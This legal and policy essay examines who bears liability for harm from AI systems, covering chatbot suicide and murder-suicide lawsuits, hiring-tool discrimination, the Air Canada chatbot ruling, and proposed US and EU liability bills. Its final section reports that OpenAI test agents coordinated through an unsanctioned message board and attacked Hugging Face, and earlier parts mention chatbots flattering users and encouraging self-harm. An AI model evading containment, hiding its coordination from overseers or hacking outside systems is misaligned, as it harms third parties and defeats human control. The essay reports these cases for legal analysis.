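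In November 2025, OpenAI responded to a lawsuit over a U.S. teenager's suicide by saying that the harm involved "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (*OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death*). It cited its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm (PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in a statement to Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming the teenager, Adam, for using the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act".

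The usage policy only weakly supports the claim that nobody could have foreseen this use, because OpenAI presumably banned it expecting some users to attempt it. The policy could help OpenAI more if the company had also designed ChatGPT to enforce the ban, but the parents allege that it did not do so adequately. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, yet no safeguard ended the conversations.

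OpenAI's argument about causation is more substantial. The company says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that Adam reported having had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). A jury would have to weigh this against the rest of the conversations. Earlier risk factors would not necessarily clear OpenAI of liability, because ChatGPT need not be the only cause of his death.

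National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. Coordination is an administrative step that lets one judge handle questions the cases share, and it does not indicate who will win. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the cases concern GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The organisation, which represents people suing OpenAI, filed three more suits in San Francisco in October.

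#### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability applies only to products, so a developer might argue that a chatbot is a service or that its answers are speech. A federal judge in Florida considered this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists negligence, product liability and wrongful death among her claims.

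In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of reliable age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let the claims against Google continue, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied a component of the product. This could matter to a company that provides a language model for someone else's app.

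The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026) rightly calls the ruling significant but procedural. Claimants can cite it as an example, but no other court has to follow it.

#### Victims who never used the product

A breach of the terms is an even weaker defence against someone who never accepted them. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then died by suicide. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. The suit for Adams's estate joined the coordinated California cases, and a federal judge has allowed the suit for Soelberg's estate to continue alongside it (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

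A developer may still argue that it owed a stranger no duty. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). US courts are usually cautious about holding one party responsible for another person's deliberate crime, so the Tesla verdict helps this claimant less than it would help an accident victim.

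#### The states' suits

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

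State suits can have different results from private ones. A state that proves deceptive marketing can often obtain penalties and a court order to change the product without proving that the deception caused a particular death, but that finding would not automatically entitle any family to damages. The suits may also make internal documents public, though the complaints are only allegations so far.

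### Is the vendor answerable for the employer's decision?

A rejected job applicant has to rely on discrimination law that is aimed mainly at employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, the applicant argues that the software vendor can also be liable because it acts as the employers' agent.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He claims that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability.

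Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. But she let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated part of their traditional role to Workday's tools by letting them reject or advance applicants. Lin contrasted these tools with a spreadsheet that an employer sets up to sort applicants by the employer's own criteria.

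In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. This lets the claimants notify other applicants, who can then choose to join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period, so the case could be very large even if it covers only a small share of them. Neither ruling decided whether the tools had discriminated against anyone.

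This theory might still apply to the hypothetical vendor despite its purpose statement. Recruiters choose whom to interview, but in a round of 4,000 applications, the tool determines which 2,900 nobody reads. An applicant could reasonably argue that the employer has delegated the power to reject. The vendor would be in a stronger position if employers set their own criteria and recruiters read every application, though few employers would then want to pay for the tool.

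If the agent theory succeeds, an applicant may be able to sue both the employer and the vendor, and the employer cannot defend itself by showing that the vendor designed the ranking. Some critics object that an agent normally acts under another party's control, whereas Workday designs its own tools. The objection has some merit, but accepting it completely would let employers delegate a decision to a company that discrimination law does not cover.

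### Can a deployer disown its system or point to a disclaimer?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger named Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket at once and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, stated on another page of its website, was not to give the discount after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

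Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about CA$812, including interest and fees.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) suggests that the decision could become a precedent for a company's duty of care over its chatbots. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal. The claim also rested on a particular false statement by a company to its own customer, so a person harmed by a less direct use of AI might find it harder to establish a duty.

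In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results, despite a general disclaimer. Schneier reports that the court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court regarded the summaries as Google's own statements, unlike ordinary search results, which link to other people's pages.

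If higher courts agree, the ruling could be expensive for Google. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on a 10% error rate and more than five trillion searches a year. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors harm nobody.

A disclaimer can prevent a loss if people can act on it, as with "Check the baggage rules before you book". The hypothetical employer would gain little by telling applicants that its rankings may be inaccurate, because applicants cannot check or correct the rankings before a recruiter stops reading.

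Developers also limit their liability through consumer terms. The AI Downside reports that Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at the greater of $100 or the previous six months' fees. Courts in the UK and the EU can strike out unfair consumer terms, so such a cap may not hold there.

Neither case settles how a developer and a deployer should share a loss. Google both built and used its system, and Air Canada's dispute was only with its passenger. If another company supplied the chatbot, the airline would have to rely on its contract with that company to recover the damages.

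### May a developer rely on an expert deployer to pass on warnings?

A developer that sells to hospitals might argue that it only needs to warn the doctors. US courts accept a similar argument for prescription drugs under the learned-intermediary doctrine. A drug manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn patients by properly warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks.

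The doctrine also affects what the patient must prove. If the warning to the doctor was inadequate, the patient usually has to show that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's decision to prescribe. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), the Supreme Court of California held that a patient can instead show that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment.

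Under the related sophisticated-user doctrine, a manufacturer need not warn trained users of a danger that people with their training should already know. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the same court applied this doctrine to an air-conditioning technician exposed to a toxic gas that forms when a common refrigerant is heated.

A supplier can sometimes rely on an expert buyer to warn others. Under *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a California asbestos case, the supplier must have warned the buyer adequately, or known that the buyer was or should have been aware of the danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on.

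These rules fit AI best when the developer has told the deployer about a specific weakness and the deployer can act on it. For example, a hospital that knows a sepsis model's scores are unreliable in the first hour can tell its doctors to use other signs during that time. If the developer supplies only an average accuracy figure, the doctors' training will not tell them which patients the model misses. A developer that knows from its logs that most hospitals ignore a warning would also struggle to show that it reasonably relied on them to follow it.

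The person using the tool must also have a real chance to exercise judgment. Some courts did not apply the learned-intermediary doctrine to mass vaccination programmes in which no doctor assessed patients individually. A tool that ranks which patients a doctor sees first may raise a similar problem, because the doctor may not know about the patients it ranked too low.

Warning the individual expert may not be enough either. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) concerned a patient injured during robotic surgery. The Supreme Court of Washington held that the manufacturer had to warn the hospital that bought the robot, even if it had warned the surgeon. The hospital decided who could use the robot and what training they needed. An AI developer can apply this ruling by sending its warnings both to the clinicians and to the people who buy and supervise the tool.

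These doctrines all concern warnings, so they do not defeat a claim that the design itself was defective. They also do little to help the hypothetical hiring vendor, because an applicant's discrimination claim does not depend on a failure to warn.

A new suit against Google may test how far a developer can rely on a deployer with less expertise. A North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued laptop, coached her in planning suicide. The case moved to a federal court in California in November 2026 (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). Google might argue that the school controlled the laptops and was responsible for supervising pupils. But a teacher may never see what the chatbot tells a child, and is not in the same position as a doctor who prescribes a drug to one patient.

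## Choosing who should bear liability

The judges in these cases had to apply rules that several legislators in Washington and Brussels want to change. The legislators disagree about whether developers or deployers should pay more often and whether good documentation should protect a developer from being sued.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

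Suppose the hypothetical hospital's ranking tool, which sometimes puts urgent patients too low on the list, causes expected harm of €100,000 a year. The developer could spend €20,000 on a better design, which would prevent €60,000 of that harm. The hospital could spend €10,000 on rechecking waiting patients, which would prevent €30,000.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
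|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Hospital only | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Developer only | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Both | 30 | 10 | 40 |

If only the developer or the hospital could act, it should be the developer. But both precautions are worth taking, since each prevents 3 units of harm for every unit spent. If the law makes the developer pay for all the harm, the hospital has no financial reason to recheck patients, and the total cost is 60. The total is 80 if the hospital pays for all of it.

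A contract can lead both the developer and the hospital to take precautions. A developer that is liable for all the harm saves 30 if the hospital rechecks its patients, which costs the hospital 10. The developer could take 15 off the price in return for the rechecks, and both would gain. A hospital that is liable for all the harm could pay the developer between 20 and 60 for the better design.

A negligence rule can have the same effect without a contract. Suppose a company that skips a worthwhile precaution must pay for all the harm that follows. If the hospital does the rechecks, a developer that skips the redesign saves 20 but faces 70 in damages. If the developer does the redesign, a hospital that skips the rechecks saves 10 but faces 40. Both therefore take their precautions, but patients bear the remaining 10 because nobody was careless. Legislators could move that cost to the developer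 by making it strictly liable and letting it recover money from a careless hospital.

Splitting every loss in half would also work with these numbers, since the redesign would save the developer 30 and the rechecks would save the hospital 15. But if the rechecks cost 20 instead of 10, no fixed split would give both companies a financial reason to act, even though both precautions would still be worthwhile.

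Insolvency weakens all these rules. Suppose the expected harm of €100,000 is a 1% yearly chance of a €10 million loss, and the redesign lowers that chance to 0.4%. A developer with assets of €3 million cannot lose more than that, so the redesign saves it only €18,000 a year (0.6% of €3 million). Because the redesign costs €20,000, the developer has no financial reason to make the change. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer charged less for the better design.

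Missing information is also a problem, because a hospital that doesn't know about the weakness won't offer to pay for a redesign, and a developer cannot reward rechecks it cannot verify. A court applying a negligence rule must also determine which precautions were available and what they would have cost. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned US senators that existing law may penalise the wrong actors and leave victims of AI harm uncompensated, and that courts, which decide one case at a time, may be slow to respond.

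### Placing more liability on developers

In September 2025, Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue a developer in federal court on four grounds:

- careless design;
- inadequate instructions or warnings;
- a broken promise about the product;
- a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer took all possible care.

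The last ground covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. Harm under the bill includes financial and reputational injury, so the bill covers more than the EU's product liability rules, and a rejected job applicant might have a claim.

Durbin argues in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley) that letting victims sue will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". In the worked example, the developer would indeed have good reason to pay for the redesign.

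The bill does less to make the hospital act. A deployer takes on the developer's liability only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. A nurse who forgets to recheck patients has done neither, so an injured patient would have to sue the hospital under state negligence law, which the bill mostly leaves in place.

Under a separate rule, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed. This protects patients and gives hospitals a strong reason to check a supplier's finances, but it could be harsh on a small clinic that used the tool carefully. The bill also makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability for these harms.

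Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. More lawsuits would raise developers' costs. But if developers don't pay for the harm their products cause, somebody else does, so the objection is persuasive only if the loss of useful products would outweigh the harm the bill prevented.

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on a narrower subject. Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Contracts give these third parties the least protection.

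#### The dispute in the European Parliament

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, would have helped claimants who had to prove fault. A court could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. In some circumstances, the court would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. A deployer that ignored the instructions for use could have faced this presumption, so deployers would have had a direct financial reason to follow them.

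The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 over whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay.

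Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which have yet to take effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, took a similar view at a summit in Dublin that month. It is reasonable to see how the Act works before adding to it, but its fines would not compensate an injured patient. Not everyone on the centre-right agrees with Kokalari. In an interview with Jahangir, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named the German MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

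### Protecting developers who publish their documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in June of that year. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish three things and keep them current:

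- a model card covering training data, tests, intended uses and limitations;
- the model's standing instructions and the guidelines used to train it;
- clear documentation for professionals on known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.

The developer could remove trade secrets from the second item only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal in writing. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

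Lummis argues that professionals already have a duty to verify what they rely on, and that disclosure lets them choose their tools sensibly (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025)). This is a good argument when a lawyer can check a citation in two minutes, but a weaker one when a doctor never sees the patients whom a tool has ranked too low. Her bill would not protect the hypothetical hiring vendor, because recruiters do not need a licence.

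#### Better documents or more paperwork?

The bill would probably improve some documents. Few developers publish all the instructions that shape their models, and immunity from lawsuits is a much larger reward than a good score in a transparency index.

But the quality standard depends partly on other companies, because a model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". Each improvement will raise the standard for everyone if "peers" means the best developers, but if it means typical developers, a thin card will qualify as long as most cards are thin. The duty to describe *known* limitations also gives developers a reason not to look for more. The bill counters this by requiring them to describe their tests and results, but a test on the wrong patients could still meet that requirement.

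The updating rule is also weak. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure. It loses immunity only if its delay causes harm after that deadline, so it could know about a fault for a month while a hospital used the tool, and still be immune. In the worst cases, a patient might be able to hold the developer liable for recklessness, but would have to prove it.

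In the hospital example, suppose that publishing the documents costs the developer 2. The developer is then immune, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend 20 on the redesign. The hospital learns of the weakness and rechecks its patients. The total cost is 82: 2 for the documents, 10 for the rechecks and 70 in remaining harm. That is lower than the 100 when nobody acts, but far higher than the 40 that a working negligence rule could achieve. The safe harbour would come close to 40 only if hospitals used the documents to demand a better design or bought from a competitor.

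A narrower safe harbour would make more sense. A developer that disclosed a specific, measured weakness could be immune from failure-to-warn claims about that weakness, but still liable if it could reasonably have fixed the design. An outside assessor could check the test results before the protection applied.

Some state proposals would protect companies from liability if they follow practices such as NIST's risk framework, while others would make developers and deployers jointly liable (MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*). Under NIST's framework, each company chooses how much risk to accept, so a safe harbour based only on the framework could protect a company that had carefully documented a bad decision.

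### Relying on existing US law

Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, think existing liability law would do more than new rules to make AI safer. Negligence law can adapt to systems nobody imagined when a statute was written, and a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers no regulator has listed.

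Nobody yet knows what existing law requires. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Courts could answer these questions in time, but not in cases that the parties settle. Until then, a hospital and its supplier cannot easily work out which precautions the law requires of each.

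Schneier would treat AI agents as the agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable when its human staff give customers wrong information, so it should not escape liability by replacing them with software. This works well for a deployer's dealings with its own customers, but it leaves open when the deployer should be able to recover its loss from the developer.

### Liability for makers and users alike

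Hawley also wants to hold both sides liable for hacking by AI agents. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that agents are products and that people who recklessly make them should be responsible for the damage (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

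*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detailed account of the bill's terms. An operator would face civil and criminal liability for knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

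Making both sides liable is a sensible response to the worked example. But "should have known" is close to a negligence standard, which is a low threshold for a prison sentence and lower than the recklessness Hawley described. Other Republicans at the hearing, including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, worried more about falling behind China.

A Senate discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would give both developers and deployers a civil duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Of these proposals, it is the closest to the negligence rule that leads both companies to act.

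### How the proposals compare and where they stand

| Proposal | Effect of documentation | Who answers for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Poor warnings can make the developer liable | The developer if the misuse was foreseeable; the deployer if it was intentional |
| RISE Act | Adequate documents make the developer immune | The professional, unless the developer was reckless or worse |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, as reported | None stated; the test is reasonable precautions | The operator if reckless; the developer if it lacked reasonable precautions |
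| Withdrawn EU directive | Ignoring instructions could count against the deployer | Whoever was at fault |

None of the US proposals appeared to have passed either house of Congress by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025) went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The RISE Act went to the Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists no later stage. Reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy had formally introduced their bill by early October. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) says they had, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes the introduction as planned.

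Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Durbin and Lummis did not seek re-election, so their bills will need new lead sponsors. Democrats won both houses in November, which should help Trahan's draft more than the RISE Act. President Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

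### When a developer's own agents cause the harm

All these ways of dividing liability assume that one company builds a system and another uses it. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI did both. METR's investigation, as summarised by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), found that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. OpenAI had not sold these agents to anyone, so there was no customer to follow instructions, and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

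The cheapest-avoider argument is clearer here than in the hospital case, and it favours holding the developer liable. The agents exploited numerous vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems, so better security might have stopped them. But escaped agents could attack any organisation on the internet, and containing the test costs one developer far less than preparing for it would cost all the possible victims. The victims also cannot negotiate with a developer whose tests they know nothing about.

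Harm from dangerous tests is a good case for strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer with reasonable containment would pay nothing for the remaining risk, however many dangerous tests it ran. Strict liability would make the developer account for that risk each time it ran a test. US courts already apply strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The main objection is that developers might run fewer safety tests and release models they understand less well. Legislators could reduce that danger by making developers strictly liable for hacking by the models they release too, so that skipping a test would not save them money.

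The AI LEAD Act fits this case badly. Its rules on defects apply to the product "at the time of sale or distribution", but a developer testing its own agents has not sold or distributed them. The bill also lets individuals and attorneys general sue but does not clearly give a company such as Hugging Face the same right.

The Hawley–Murphy proposal fits better, because a developer that tests its agents' hacking skills can hardly deny knowing about them. At the September hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested that Congress let people harmed by an AI agent's cyberattack sue the developer and deployer under the hacking statute. The statute already allows some private claims, but not for negligent software design. Ohm also recommended strict liability, but only for serious physical injury or death, so strict liability would not cover an attack that harmed only computer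 systems.

In Europe, van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a related idea after the intrusion, according to a Politico report cited by Stanciuc. His framework would apply to companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It would cover OpenAI and its closest competitors but not the maker of a hiring tool, which is a sensible boundary for this kind of harm. But it would help a company like Hugging Face less if the victim had to prove that the developer was careless, since most of the evidence would be on the developer's servers.
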